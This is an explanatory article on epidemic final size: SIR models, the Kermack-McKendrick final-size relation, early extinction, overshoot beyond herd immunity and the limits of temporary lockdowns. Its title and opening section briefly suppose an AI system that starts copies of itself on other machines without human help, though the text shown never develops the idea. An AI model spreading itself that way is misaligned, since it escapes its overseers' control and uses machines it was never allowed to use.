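# Epidemic final size: why outbreaks leave some hosts uninfected, and whether self-copying AI would

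## How an epidemic is modelled, and the question of why it stops

An epidemic is a rise, and usually a later fall, in the number of hosts (people, animals or machines) carrying an infection. Its final size is the fraction of initially susceptible hosts that catch the infection before it dies out. This fraction is often less than one, meaning that some hosts are never infected even though they had no immunity at the start.

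The standard explanation goes back to Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*. They imagined one infected person entering a community and asked whether the resulting epidemic ends only when no susceptible people are left, or can end while many of them remain. They concluded that it can end early, even if the disease itself does not change. The same question applies to a computer worm, which copies itself from machine to machine, and would apply to an AI system that could start working copies of itself on other machines without human help.

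### Starvation or a weakening germ

Doctors had been arguing about the end of epidemics for at least a century by then. In 1819 smallpox killed 530 people in Norwich, an English city of about 40,000. John Cross, a surgeon there, wrote that the disease had expired "as it were, of starvation". Olson and Reluga (2024), in *John Cross, epidemic theory, and mathematically modeling the Norwich smallpox epidemic*, think he may have been the first person to blame a shortage of susceptible people for the end of an epidemic. Cross also estimated that three quarters of the susceptible population had fallen ill, so by his own figures the epidemic ended while a quarter of them could still have caught the disease.

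Heesterbeek (2005), in *The Law of Mass-Action in Epidemiology*, sorts the later nineteenth-century explanations into two hypotheses, which he names after John Snow and the statistician William Farr. Snow argued in 1853 that an epidemic ends because susceptible people become scarce. Farr held in 1866 that the infectious agent loses potency with every person it passes through. The question was still open in 1909, when *The Causation of Epidemics*, published in The Hospital, reported a lecture by John Brownlee, the main mathematical defender of Farr's view, in which he attributed an epidemic's end to one or the other of these causes.

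Three years before that lecture, William Hamer, a London public health doctor, did a small calculation that undercut both. He was studying the measles epidemics that returned to London about every two years. He reasoned that at the peak of an epidemic, each case infects an average of one other person. About 14 weeks later, new cases were falling from roughly 2,500 in one fortnight to 2,000 in the next, so each case was infecting an average of only 0.8 people. Hamer estimated that the number of susceptible people had dropped by 30,000 over those 14 weeks. If that drop fully explained the decline, 30,000 was a fifth of the susceptible people present at the peak. There would then have been 150,000 susceptible people at the peak and 120,000 left 14 weeks later, when the epidemic was already shrinking.

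Hamer concluded that it was absurd to think an epidemic ends because every susceptible person has caught the disease, and that there was no need to suppose the germ had weakened. His figure of 150,000 depends on nothing else having changed, so the calculation shows that a modest fall in the number of susceptible people could explain the decline, but does not prove that it did.

Animal experiments moved opinion in the same direction. From 1918 the bacteriologist William Topley, later with Graham Wilson, ran epidemics among caged laboratory mice. *The great balancing debate* (Robertson, 2025) describes how their attention had shifted by 1923 from the germ's virulence to the mice's resistance. In one experiment they added two infectious mice to each of several cages. The infection killed 70% of the 30 unimmunised mice in one cage and none of the 30 immunised mice in another. The infectious mice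 all came from the same earlier epidemic, so the difference lay in the hosts. This is good evidence that immunity can prevent an epidemic, but weaker evidence that immunity built up during an epidemic ends it.

Kermack and McKendrick made the general argument that nobody can infer from the end of an epidemic either that the germ has weakened or that the susceptible people have run out, because an epidemic among equally susceptible people, with a germ that never changes, also rises and falls. They did not claim that germs never weaken.

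### Three groups and two rates

The simplest model that behaves this way, called SIR, divides the population into susceptible, infected and removed hosts. Susceptible hosts can still catch the infection. Infected hosts have it and can pass it on. Removed hosts had it and no longer catch or transmit it, because they are immune or dead or, if they are machines, patched or disconnected. According to Heesterbeek, McKendrick had published the model's equations on his own in 1914. The 1927 paper contains them as a special case of a theory in which a patient's infectiousness and chance of recovery can change from day to day during the illness.

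S, I and R are the fractions of the population that are susceptible, infected and removed. Two rates govern movement between these groups. The transmission rate, β, is the number of hosts that one infected host would infect per day if all the others were susceptible. The removal rate, γ, is the rate at which infected hosts stop being infectious. The mean infectious period is 1/γ, so if γ is 0.2 per day, it is five days.

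Three equations describe the change in each group over time:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The first equation gives the rate at which the susceptible group shrinks. Each infected host has enough contact to infect β others per day if all of them were susceptible, but only a fraction S are, so it infects βS. Multiplying by I, the fraction of hosts that are infected, gives the new infections per day as a fraction of the population. In the second equation, the same quantity, βSI, flows into the infected group, while γI flows out through recovery or death. In the third equation, that outflow enters the removed group, where hosts stay.

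Dividing β by γ gives the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of hosts that one infected host infects when all the others are susceptible. (This R does not stand for the removed group.) A host that infects 0.4 others per day and stays infectious for five days on average has an R0 of 2. If R0 is below 1, each infected host infects fewer than one other on average, and a newly introduced infection dies out.

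R0 describes the start of an epidemic. As the susceptible fraction of hosts, S, falls, more of each infected host's contacts are with hosts that can't be infected. The average number it infects falls to R0 × S in this model, which epidemiologists call the effective reproduction number. With an R0 of 2, this number is 1.6 when 80% of hosts are still susceptible and 1 when half are. When it reaches 1, new infections balance removals and the number of infected hosts peaks. After that, as Kermack and McKendrick noted, an infected individual is more likely to recover or die than to become the source of another infection.

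They expressed this turning point as a density, the number of susceptible people per unit of area, because they assumed that people in crowded places meet more often. Below that density, an introduced case starts no epidemic. Just above it, a small increase in crowding or infectiousness can produce a large epidemic. They thought this might explain why big epidemics seem to arise from very little cause.

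### What the equations take for granted

The equations hold only under some strong assumptions. One is that the population is closed, meaning that nobody is born, moves in or leaves, and the only deaths are those the disease causes. Kermack and McKendrick argued that this was reasonable because an epidemic is short compared with a human life. It would be a poor assumption for measles in London over several decades, because births keep supplying new susceptible children.

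Mixing is random, meaning that any two hosts are as likely to meet as any other two. McKendrick borrowed this idea from chemistry, where molecules in a well-stirred vessel collide at a rate proportional to the product of their concentrations, and this is the source of the product SI in the equations. In 1929 Herbert Soper, one of the first researchers to test the idea against data, tried to reproduce Glasgow's measles records with a model of this kind and was unhappy with the result. He suspected that the chemical analogy was false, since people have comparatively few contacts and choose many of them. Heesterbeek accepts that no real contact process follows the rule, but defends it as a null model, a baseline for measuring the effect of more realistic contact patterns.

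All hosts in the model are also equally easy to infect and, once infected, equally infectious. Because γ is constant, an infected host's chance of recovering or dying today is the same whether it caught the infection yesterday or a month ago. Individual infectious periods therefore vary widely around the mean, with many short ones and a few very long ones.

Kermack and McKendrick compared a curve from their model with weekly plague deaths in Bombay from December 1905 to July 1906. They found a rough match, but conceded that none of their assumptions strictly held there. The match is weaker evidence for the model than they realised. Olson and Reluga, drawing on earlier work by Nicolas Bacaër, point out that fleas were carrying plague to people from rats and mice, in a seasonal cycle that had been running since at least 1897. A rise and fall that follows the seasons is poor evidence that the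 supply of susceptible hosts was controlling the epidemic, so the case for the model has to rest on other outbreaks.

The final assumption is that recovered hosts are permanently immune. Dropping this assumption, or removing recovery altogether, produces a different model.

| Model | What happens to an infected host |
|---|---|
| SIR | It stops transmitting for good, because it is immune, dead, patched or disconnected |
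| SI | It stays infected and keeps transmitting |
| SIS | It recovers and is susceptible again at once |
| SIRS | It recovers, is immune for a while, then becomes susceptible again |

Measles, rubella and chickenpox leave immunity, so they suit the SIR model. Gonorrhoea, which *Mathematical epidemiology is not an oxymoron* lists among the infections that leave none, suits SIS. McKendrick described an SI epidemic in 1912, two years before he published the SIR equations. His example was an itch spreading through a fixed population of guinea pigs that never recover from it. He and Kermack covered the SIRS case in a 1932 sequel, which includes a closed population whose members gain immunity but can later catch the disease again. MacTutor's *Contributions to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics* reprints the sequel's summary. The choice of model matters because in SI, SIS and SIRS, unlike in SIR,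 an infection may reach every host or never die out.

### An outbreak with an R0 of 2

The slowing of an SIR epidemic is easiest to see one generation of cases at a time. Lowell Reed and Wade Hampton Frost, of Johns Hopkins University, devised a model for this in the late 1920s, and taught it to their students with a box of coloured marbles and a sloping trough. Engelmann (2021), in *A box, a trough and marbles*, traces its history. Each case is infectious for one generation and then immune. The number of new cases in the next generation is

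C(t+1) = S(t) × (1 − q^C(t))

Here C(t) is the number of current cases, and S(t) is now the number, rather than the fraction, of people still susceptible. The probability that a susceptible person avoids one particular case for the whole generation is q. A susceptible person therefore avoids all the current cases with probability q^C(t), and otherwise becomes a new case.

Frost's example began with one case among 100 susceptible people, and each person was in contact with two others per generation. That corresponds to an R0 of about 2 and a q of 0.98. The formula gives the following figures, which are fractional because it calculates averages.

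| Generation | Cases | People still susceptible | New infections per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 98.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 94.1 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 87.0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 11.6 | 75.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 15.8 | 59.6 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 16.3 | 43.3 | 0.7 |
| 7 | 12.1 | 31.2 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 6.8 | 24.4 | 0.5 |

For the first few generations, the number of cases nearly doubles each time because almost everyone a case meets is susceptible. By generation 5, about 40 of the original 100 people have caught the infection. Each case still has two contacts, but on average only 1.2 of them are with susceptible people. Some of those people also meet a second case but can be infected only once, so each case infects about 1.0 people on average. The outbreak stops growing and then shrinks, although the germ is as infectious as it was at the start. By generation 8, each case infects about half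 a person on average. About 24 people are still susceptible, and most of them will never catch the infection.

Real outbreaks also depend on luck, especially while there are only one or two cases. The marbles were meant to demonstrate this. Shaking the box put them in a new random order for each generation, and a susceptible marble caught the infection if it landed next to an infected one. Engelmann reproduces three runs, each starting with one case among 100 susceptible marbles. Two grew into epidemics of 73 and 84 cases. In the third, the first case infected nobody, so the outbreak ended without any shortage of susceptible marbles.

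## The final-size relation and the hosts who escape

Frost's imaginary outbreak, with an R0 of about 2, still had 24 susceptible people in its eighth generation. If his formula runs on until the cases disappear, about 19 of the original 100 people escape. A single equation gives almost the same answer without following the outbreak from one generation to the next. If s is the escape fraction, meaning the fraction of initially susceptible hosts that never catch the infection, then

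s = exp(−R0(1 − s))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Epidemiologists call the equation the final-size relation, and it goes back to Kermack and McKendrick's 1927 paper. For an R0 of 2, it gives an s of 0.20, or 20 people in 100. The equation assumes a very large population, which accounts for the small difference from Frost's 19.

### Deriving it from the SIR equations

Britton (2009), in *Stochastic epidemic models*, gets the relation by dividing the first SIR equation by the third. The susceptible fraction falls at the rate βSI, while the removed fraction grows at the rate γI. Dividing one by the other gives

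dS/dR = −βSI/γI = −R0 × S

The infected fraction, I, cancels, and so does time. What remains is the fall in the susceptible fraction for each small increase in the removed fraction, however long that increase takes. Moving S to the left-hand side gives

dS/S = −R0 × dR

At the start, almost every host is susceptible, so S is 1 and R is 0. Integrating from there to any later moment gives ln S = −R0 × R, or S = exp(−R0 × R).

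By the end, no infected hosts are left, because infected hosts keep moving into the removed group and never come back, and that group cannot grow larger than the population. Every host is then either still susceptible or removed. Substituting s for the susceptible fraction and 1 − s for the removed fraction in the last equation gives the final-size relation.

A small correction is necessary if many hosts are infected at the start. Britton multiplies the right-hand side by the fraction of the population that was initially susceptible. With an R0 of 2 and 1% of hosts infected at the start, the fraction that escapes is 0.200 instead of 0.203.

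### Deriving it from one host's luck

The second derivation finds the probability that a randomly chosen host avoids infection. Barril, Bliman and Cuadrado (2023) take this approach in *Final Size for Epidemic Models with Asymptomatic Transmission*. Here a transmission means any contact close enough to infect a susceptible host, even if the host it reaches has already had the infection and is unaffected. Each infected host makes R0 transmissions on average, each to a random member of a population of N hosts, so the chance that a particular infected host transmits to another particular host is R0/N.

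If the epidemic infects a fraction z of the population, the chosen host has to avoid transmissions from zN infected hosts. The probability of avoiding them all is

(1 − R0/N)^(zN)

As N grows, this approaches exp(−R0 × z). All hosts are alike in this model, so the probability that one host escapes is also the fraction that escape. Replacing z with 1 − s gives the final-size relation again.

Diekmann, Inaba and Thieme (2025), in *Mathematical epidemiology of infectious diseases*, describe the relation as a consistency condition, though it may look circular because the final size appears on both sides. The number of infected hosts determines how many transmissions occur, which determines how many hosts catch the infection, and this last number must match the first.

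With 1,000 hosts and an R0 of 2, the final-size relation holds when 797 hosts catch the infection. Those 797 hosts make about 1,594 transmissions. Half of these go to hosts that have already caught the infection, and 203 hosts receive none by chance.

The same reasoning explains why s cannot be zero. If every host caught the infection, they would together make an average of R0 transmissions per host. Because transmissions reach hosts at random, some hosts would receive several and a fraction exp(−R0) would receive none, which contradicts the assumption that every host was infected. The escape fraction is always a little larger than exp(−R0), and it reaches zero only if R0 is infinite, as it would be if infected hosts never stopped transmitting.

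### How many escape at each R0

No simple rearrangement puts s alone on one side, but repeated guessing works. Keeling and Shattock (2012), in *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine*, start by assuming that everybody catches the infection, so s is 0. They put this guess into the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. For an R0 of 2, the steps are:

| Step | Guess for s | exp(−2(1 − s)) |
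|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.177 |
| 3 | 0.177 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 0.193 | 0.199 |
| 5 | 0.199 | 0.202 |

The first estimate is that 13.5% of hosts would escape even if everyone else were infected. Those hosts would not transmit to anyone, so a few more would escape, and the next estimate is higher. The estimates settle at 20.3%.

Setting s to 1 also satisfies the equation for any R0, because if nobody catches the infection, nobody passes it on. This is the only solution when R0 is 1 or less. When R0 is above 1, there is also a smaller solution, which describes a full epidemic.

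| R0 | Fraction infected (z) | Escape fraction (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

The escape fraction shrinks quickly as R0 rises. Above an R0 of about 3, the fraction is close to exp(−R0), so adding 1 to R0 divides the fraction by roughly three.

Going from the final size to R0 is easier, because the relation can be rearranged in that direction:

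R0 = −ln(1 − z)/z

| Percentage of hosts infected | R0 needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 |
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 99% | 4.7 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 |

When nearly all hosts have caught the infection, estimating R0 this way requires a very accurate count of those who escaped. The estimate is 6.9 if 0.1% escaped and 4.7 if 1% did.

### Why the speed of spread does not matter

R0 is the only parameter in the relation. Multiplying both β and γ by ten makes the epidemic run ten times as fast, but it infects the same fraction of hosts because R0 is unchanged.

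The relation also holds in Kermack and McKendrick's full theory, where infectiousness can vary during the illness. Diekmann and colleagues show that the escape fraction still depends only on R0, now defined as a host's expected transmission over the whole infection. A latent period, when a host is infected but cannot yet infect others, delays transmissions without changing their number, so it does not affect the final size. The length of the latent period therefore cannot be estimated from final sizes alone, as *Statistical inference for stochastic epidemic models with three levels of mixing* (2009) points out.

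Extra stages of illness do not change the final size either, unless they change the number of transmissions. *Dynamic properties of Kermack-McKendrick-like models* (Diallo, Ezzinbi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a COVID-19 model that divides the population into 13 groups, several of them for patients in hospital wards and intensive care. The lengths of hospital stays do not appear in the final-size relation, because hospital patients in the model do not infect anyone.

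*A primer on the use of probability generating functions in infectious disease* (Miller, 2018) represents an epidemic as a network of arrows fixed before the epidemic begins. Each arrow runs from a host to another host it would transmit to if infected, and is labeled with how long that transmission would take. The hosts that catch the infection are those that can be reached by following arrows from the first case. Changing the delays affects when the infection reaches a host, but not whether it does. *Modeling complex systems* (2021) uses a similar random network to reach the same conclusion.

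The arrows also show why about the same fraction of hosts escape even if some infected hosts are much more infectious than others. If every host in one population has two outgoing arrows, and in another of the same size a tenth of hosts have 20 each and the rest have none, both populations have the same total number of arrows. Since every arrow points to a random host, the incoming arrows are distributed in almost the same way. This result holds only if the most infectious hosts are no easier to infect than anyone else.

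Miller tested this with 500,000 simulations in populations of 100 and 1,000. In one version with an R0 of 2, the number of infections per case varied around 2 as counts of random events usually do. In another, each case infected either three hosts or none. The large outbreaks typically infected the same proportion of the population in both versions.

### Changes that break the relation

The relation requires that the chance of one host transmitting to another does not depend on when the first host was infected. Miller (2018), in *Mathematical models of SIR disease spread with combined non-sexual and sexual transmission*, gives seasonal diseases as an example where this fails. If an infection spreads half as easily in summer, a host infected in June makes fewer transmissions than one infected in January. The number of infected hosts then does not determine the number of transmissions, so finding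 the final size requires calculating the whole course of the epidemic.

The same problem arises when people become more careful as cases rise. Barril and colleagues know of no general way to find the final size then without calculating the course of the epidemic, although the highest and lowest transmission rates put limits on it. *Epidemics with Behavior* (2021) models people who keep their distance while infection is common and stop as it disappears. Fewer of them catch the infection than in the ordinary SIR model.

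*Failure of monotonicity in epidemic models* (2020) proves that when the transmission rate changes over time, higher transmission can lead to fewer infections. Suppose an infection has an R0 of 3 without restrictions, and restrictions will end on a fixed date. If they are strict enough to prevent almost all cases until then, nearly everyone is still susceptible when they end, and the epidemic that follows infects 94% of people.

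Looser restrictions might reduce R0 only to 1.5, allowing a first wave to infect 58% of people before the end date and leaving 42% susceptible. If a few cases remain, each infects about 1.25 others at the start of the second wave, because 3 × 0.42 is about 1.25. The second wave infects another 16% of the population, for a total of 74%. This reversal cannot happen if the transmission rate never rises during the epidemic.

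If transmission depends on how many hosts are still susceptible, rather than on the date, a different version of the relation applies. *SIR Model with Stochastic Transmission* (2020) derives one that can be written as

1 − s = γ × ∫ dx/a(x), integrated from x = s to x = 1

Here a(x) is the number of hosts that one infected host infects per day when a fraction x of hosts are susceptible. In the ordinary SIR model, a(x) is βx, and the formula reduces to the usual relation. As s approaches zero, the integral grows without limit, but the left-hand side can never be more than 1, which again shows that some hosts must escape.

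If infected hosts instead waste no transmissions on hosts that have already caught the infection, a(x) stays equal to β as long as any susceptible hosts remain. When R0 is above 1, the only solution is then s = 1, which means no epidemic, so any epidemic that takes off infects every host. Recovery alone therefore doesn't explain why some hosts escape. Some transmissions must also be wasted, as they are when they land at random.

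Fixed contacts also affect the final size. In a well-mixed population, each transmission goes to a new random host, but a host with only four contacts can infect at most four others, however long it stays infectious. A few very long infectious periods therefore cannot make up for many short ones. *A monotonic relationship between the variability of the infectious period and final size* (2017) examines this effect in networks, where more variation around the same average infectious period means a smaller epidemic.

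Finally, the relation assumes that each host catches the infection at most once. *Final-Size Solutions for SIRI Models with Vaccination* extends the relation to a disease that leaves recovered hosts partly susceptible. If immunity wears off completely, there may be no final size to calculate. In Diallo and colleagues' model, an infection with an R0 above 1 can then remain in the population indefinitely.

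### When less than one host escapes

The escape fraction is never zero, but in a finite population it can amount to less than one host. For a population of 8 billion, roughly the number of people alive today, the relation gives the following average numbers of hosts who escape.

| R0 | Escape fraction | Average number of hosts that escape |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 56 million |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 360,000 |
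| 15 | 0.0000003 | 2,400 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 16 |
| 25 | 0.00000000001 | 0.1 |

An average of 0.1 means that about nine out of ten such epidemics would infect every host. When R0 is large, the average number of hosts that escape is close to N × exp(−R0). It falls to one when R0 equals the natural logarithm of the population size, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 hosts, 13.8 for a million and 22.8 for 8 billion. So an infection with an R0 of 10 would probably reach every host in a well-mixed population of 1,000, but would miss hundreds of thousands in one of 8 billion.

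The number of hosts that escape varies by chance around these averages. *Relaxation of monotone coupling conditions* (Daly and Johnson, 2017) describes a theorem by Ball and Barbour for large populations in which R0 is between half the logarithm of the population size and the full logarithm. In that range, the number approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of rare, independent events. With 8 billion hosts and an R0 of 20, usually between about 8 and 25 would escape. With an R0 of 22.8, an average of one would escape, and there would be a 37% chance that none did.

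These tiny numbers depend heavily on the assumption that all hosts are equally easy to reach. Among 8 billion people, those with almost no contact with others would easily outnumber the 16 expected to escape by chance.

For more moderate values of R0, Keeling and Shattock say that the relation is a close approximation in populations of about 1,000 hosts or more, as long as the epidemic takes off and R0 is not too close to 1. Random variation in the number of infected hosts grows with the square root of the population size, so a population 100 times as large has ten times as much variation in the number infected but a tenth as much in the percentage. An exact formula exists for small populations, although *Stochastic epidemics in a homogeneous community* (2018) says that it can be numerically unstable in large ones.

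### Outbreaks that die out by chance

All these figures apply to epidemics that take off. Many introductions of an infection don't lead to an epidemic, even when R0 is well above 1, because the first few cases happen to infect nobody, as in the third run of the marble experiment. The next introduction could still cause a full epidemic.

The chance of early extinction can be calculated by treating the first cases as separate chains of infection, since they are unlikely to meet the same hosts. Let q be the probability that a chain starting with one case dies out. In the SIR model with an R0 of 2, an infected host transmits at twice the rate at which it stops being infectious. There is therefore a 1/3 chance that it stops before its next transmission, and a 2/3 chance that it transmits first. If it transmits, there are two infected hosts, and both of their chains have to die out:

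q = 1/3 + (2/3) × q²

The two solutions are 1 and 1/2, and Miller's primer shows that the smaller one is correct. Half of all single introductions therefore die out. More generally, a single introduction dies out with probability 1/R0 in the SIR model when R0 is above 1.

Unlike the final size, this probability depends on how much infectiousness varies between hosts. The table compares four infections that all have an R0 of 2 and infect 80% of hosts if they take off. The last one represents superspreading, in which a small share of cases causes most of the infections. It uses the same distribution for this as *Quantifying the impact of individual and collective compliance with infection control measures* (Roberts, Jamrozik and colleagues, 2023).

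| Pattern of infectiousness | Cases that infect nobody | Chance of early extinction |
|---|---|---|
| All hosts equally infectious for the same length of time | 14% | 20% |
| Each case infects three hosts or none | 33% | 37% |
| SIR model, with widely varying infectious periods | 33% | 50% |
| Strong superspreading | 66% | 84% |

The 20% in the first row equals the escape fraction for an R0 of 2. In Miller's network of arrows, an outbreak dies out early if following the arrows forwards from the first case reaches only a few hosts. A host escapes a large epidemic if following the arrows backwards from that host reaches only a few others. When all hosts are equally infectious, outgoing and incoming arrows follow the same distribution, which is why the two probabilities are equal. Superspreading changes the distribution of outgoing arrows but not of incoming ones, so it makes early extinction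 more likely without changing the final size.

Repeated introductions make an epidemic much more likely to start, because it is avoided only if every chain of infection dies out. With ten initial cases and an R0 of 2, the chance that all the chains die out is about 0.1% in the SIR model, but about 17% with strong superspreading.

Britton ran 10,000 simulations of an infection with an R0 of 1.5, each starting with one case in a population of 1,000. The infection died out early in 67.8% of them, close to the predicted 66.7%. In the rest, the number of infected hosts was nearly always within 100 of the 583 that the final-size relation predicts. A clear gap separated the small outbreaks from the large ones. The average over all 10,000 simulations would be about 190 infected hosts, which falls in that gap, so almost none of the outbreaks were close to the average size.

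## Overshoot beyond the herd immunity threshold

Overshoot is the fraction of the population that catches the infection after the epidemic peaks. In Frost's outbreak, cases peaked in generation 6, when 43 of the original 100 people were still susceptible. About 19 of them escaped infection, so roughly 24 caught it after the peak. In the SIR model, overshoot can reach almost 30%.

### The threshold and the peak

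Infections peak when the effective reproduction number, R0 times the susceptible fraction S, falls to 1, so S is 1/R0 at the peak. By then, the fraction of hosts that have caught the infection is 1 − 1/R0, which is the herd immunity threshold. The threshold is a half for an R0 of 2 and two thirds for an R0 of 3.

The same fraction applies to vaccination. If 1 − 1/R0 of hosts are immune before the infection arrives, an infected host infects at most one other on average, and no large epidemic follows. Bootsma, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of host population heterogeneity on epidemic outbreaks*, warn that reaching the threshold through an epidemic is much less reassuring. In their thought experiment, nearly every infectious host suddenly disappears, and the population has herd immunity if the few that remain cannot restart the outbreak. In a real epidemic the infectious hosts do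 not disappear, and in the SIR model their number peaks when the population reaches the threshold.

To find how many there are, divide the second SIR equation by the first:

dI/dS = −1 + 1/(R0 × S)

Integrating this shows that S + I − ln(S)/R0 stays the same throughout the epidemic. At the start S is almost 1 and I is almost 0, so the total is 1. Setting S to 1/R0 then gives the infected fraction at the peak:

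I = 1 − 1/R0 − ln(R0)/R0

For an R0 of 2, this is 15%. In a city of a million people, 500,000 would still be susceptible at the peak, 347,000 would have recovered or died, and 153,000 would be infectious. Those 153,000 infect slightly fewer than one other person each on average, and the people they infect pass it on to fewer still. The chains of infection gradually die out, but not before another 297,000 people are infected. Di Lauro, Kiss and Miller (2021) point out in *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* that people who have escaped infection so far face their greatest risk at the peak.

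The size of the overshoot therefore depends on how many hosts are infectious when the population reaches the threshold. Suppose restrictions had slowed the same epidemic, so that only 1% of people were infectious when half were still susceptible. If the restrictions then ended, another 9% of the population would catch the infection, instead of 30%. If only 0.1% were infectious, another 3% would catch it. In this model, an epidemic starts to decline at the threshold, but it ends close to the threshold only if very few hosts are infectious at that point.

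### An upper limit of 29.84%

The fraction of hosts still susceptible at the peak is 1/R0, and the fraction that escape is s, so

overshoot = 1/R0 − s

| R0 | Herd immunity threshold | Infectious at the peak | Overshoot | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 6% | 25% | 58% |
| 2 | 50% | 15% | 30% | 80% |
| 3 | 67% | 30% | 27% | 94% |
| 5 | 80% | 48% | 19% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 90% | 67% | 10% | 99.995% |

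Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model*, proved that overshoot is never more than 0.2984 of the population. Their proof starts from the rearranged final-size relation, written here with s instead of z:

R0 = ln(s)/(s − 1)

Substituting this into the formula for overshoot leaves s as the only unknown:

overshoot = (s − 1)/ln(s) − s

This expression approaches zero as s approaches 1, when almost nobody catches the infection, and also as s approaches 0, when almost everybody does. In between it is positive, so it must have a maximum. Differentiating it with respect to s and setting the result to zero gives

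(ln s)² = ln s − 1 + 1/s

The only solution below 1 is s = 0.1664. Putting that value into the formulas gives an overshoot of 0.2984 and an R0 of 2.151. About five out of six hosts catch the infection in this epidemic, and more than a third of those infections happen after the peak.

Overshoot is largest at an R0 of 2.151. When R0 is only slightly above 1, the whole epidemic is small. When R0 is large, the infection spreads so fast that most hosts have caught it before the peak, leaving few to infect afterwards. Raising R0 reduces both 1/R0 and s, and overshoot is the gap between them. Up to 2.151, s falls faster, so the gap widens. Beyond that, s is already close to zero and can't fall much further, while 1/R0 continues to shrink, so the gap narrows.

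The share of all infections that happen after the peak has no such maximum. It falls steadily as R0 rises, from 43% at an R0 of 1.5 to 10% at an R0 of 10. Nguyen and colleagues write in their supplement that it reaches 100% as R0 approaches 1, but their own formula gives 50%, as expected, because a very small epidemic rises and falls almost symmetrically.

### Overshoot in other models

The limit also holds in Kermack and McKendrick's full theory, where infectiousness varies during the illness, because the final-size relation is the same. In that theory, overshoot has to mean infections beyond 1 − 1/R0 rather than infections after the peak, since the two no longer coincide exactly. Bootsma and colleagues give the example of a model with a latent period, where the number of hosts carrying the infection peaks at the threshold, but the number of infectious hosts peaks later because some carriers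 are not yet infectious.

Nguyen and colleagues show that vaccination lowers the maximum overshoot to 0.2984 × (1 − V) when a fraction V of the population is immune from the start. They also found smaller overshoots when vaccination continues during the epidemic, whether at a constant rate or faster when more people are infected.

The follow-up paper *Upper Bounds on Overshoot in SIR Models with Nonlinear Incidence* (Nguyen, 2023) replaces the rate of new infections, βSI, with β × f(S) × I, where f(S) can be various functions of the susceptible fraction. When f(S) is e^S − 1, overshoot reaches its maximum of 0.296 at a β/γ of 1.7, where each infected host in this model initially infects about 2.9 others. Overshoot also stays large over a wider range of transmission rates than in the SIR model.

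The same method gives a maximum of 0.25 if f(S) is S² and 0.33 if f(S) is the square root of S, so 0.2984 is not a universal limit. With the square root, infected hosts waste fewer transmissions on hosts that have already caught the infection, so the epidemic grows for longer and more hosts catch it after the peak.

Nguyen also simulated epidemics in networks of 200 hosts with an average of seven contacts each. When all hosts had similar numbers of contacts, the average overshoot reached a maximum of around 0.3, and chance pushed some epidemics above the limit. Larger differences in the number of contacts lowered this maximum. At high transmission rates, however, moderately unequal networks had more overshoot than equal ones. Well-connected hosts tend to catch the infection first, so the epidemic peaks earlier. The infection then spreads slowly among hosts with few contacts, and many of those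 cases come after the peak.

An infection with a second route of transmission can behave differently. *Coupling plankton and cholera dynamics* (2025) models cholera that people can also catch through zooplankton, tiny animals that live in water. In one example, increasing transmission through zooplankton by 50% raised infections before the peak by 7% and the overshoot by 30%.

Differences between hosts also complicate the threshold. Oz, Rubinstein and Safra (2020), in *Heterogeneity and Superspreading Effect on Herd Immunity*, calculated that the effective reproduction number falls faster when some people are more infectious and easier to infect than others. The most exposed people catch the infection early and stop spreading it, so the epidemic starts to decline after fewer infections. Bootsma and colleagues add that the number of infections needed can depend on who was infected first, so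 a mixed population may have no single threshold for an epidemic. Household structure can even raise the threshold. If people are vaccinated at random and do not change their contacts afterward, the vaccination threshold is still 1 − 1/R0.

### The most that temporary restrictions can achieve

The term "overshoot" appears in work on controlling an infection that could return after the first outbreak. *What is the best control strategy for multiple infectious disease outbreaks?* (Handel, Longini and Antia, 2006) compared restrictions that were too weak, too strong and just right. *How to Minimize the Attack Rate during Multiple Influenza Outbreaks* (Fung, Antia and Handel, 2012) took the idea further with an influenza model in which restrictions are possible only during the first outbreak and confer no immunity.

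If the restrictions are weak, the first outbreak overshoots the threshold almost as far as it would have without them. If they are very strong, they stop the first outbreak while most people are still susceptible. When the infection returns, nothing slows the second outbreak, and the total number of infections may be just as high. The best restrictions let the susceptible fraction fall only to 1/R0 by the end of the first outbreak.

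In the SIR model, temporary restrictions cannot reduce the final size below the herd immunity threshold, 1 − 1/R0. Suppose they end when more than 1/R0 of hosts are susceptible and a few are still infected. Each infected host then infects more than one other on average, so cases rise again until the susceptible fraction has fallen to 1/R0, and the new wave then overshoots as well. Bliman and Duprez (2020), in *How Best Can Finite-Time Social Distancing Reduce Epidemic Final Size?*, state this as a limit on the escape fraction, which cannot be more than 1/R0 if restrictions end after a finite time.

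Bliman and Duprez calculated how close a lockdown could come to this limit, using estimates for COVID-19 in France in spring 2020. R0 was 2.9, which puts the threshold at 65.5%. They compared a complete lockdown, which stops all transmission, with one as strict as the French lockdown, which cut transmission to 23% of its normal rate. For each, they chose the starting date that minimised the final size.

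| Length of lockdown | Final size with a complete lockdown | Final size with a lockdown of French strength |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 30 days | 74.5% | 77.8% |
| 60 days | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| 90 days | 66.0% | 66.9% |

The best time to start the complete lockdown was when the population reached the herd immunity threshold. By then almost 30% of the population, about 20 million people, would have been infected at once, which Bliman and Duprez considered unsustainable. The actual lockdown began about two months earlier because it was meant to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed.

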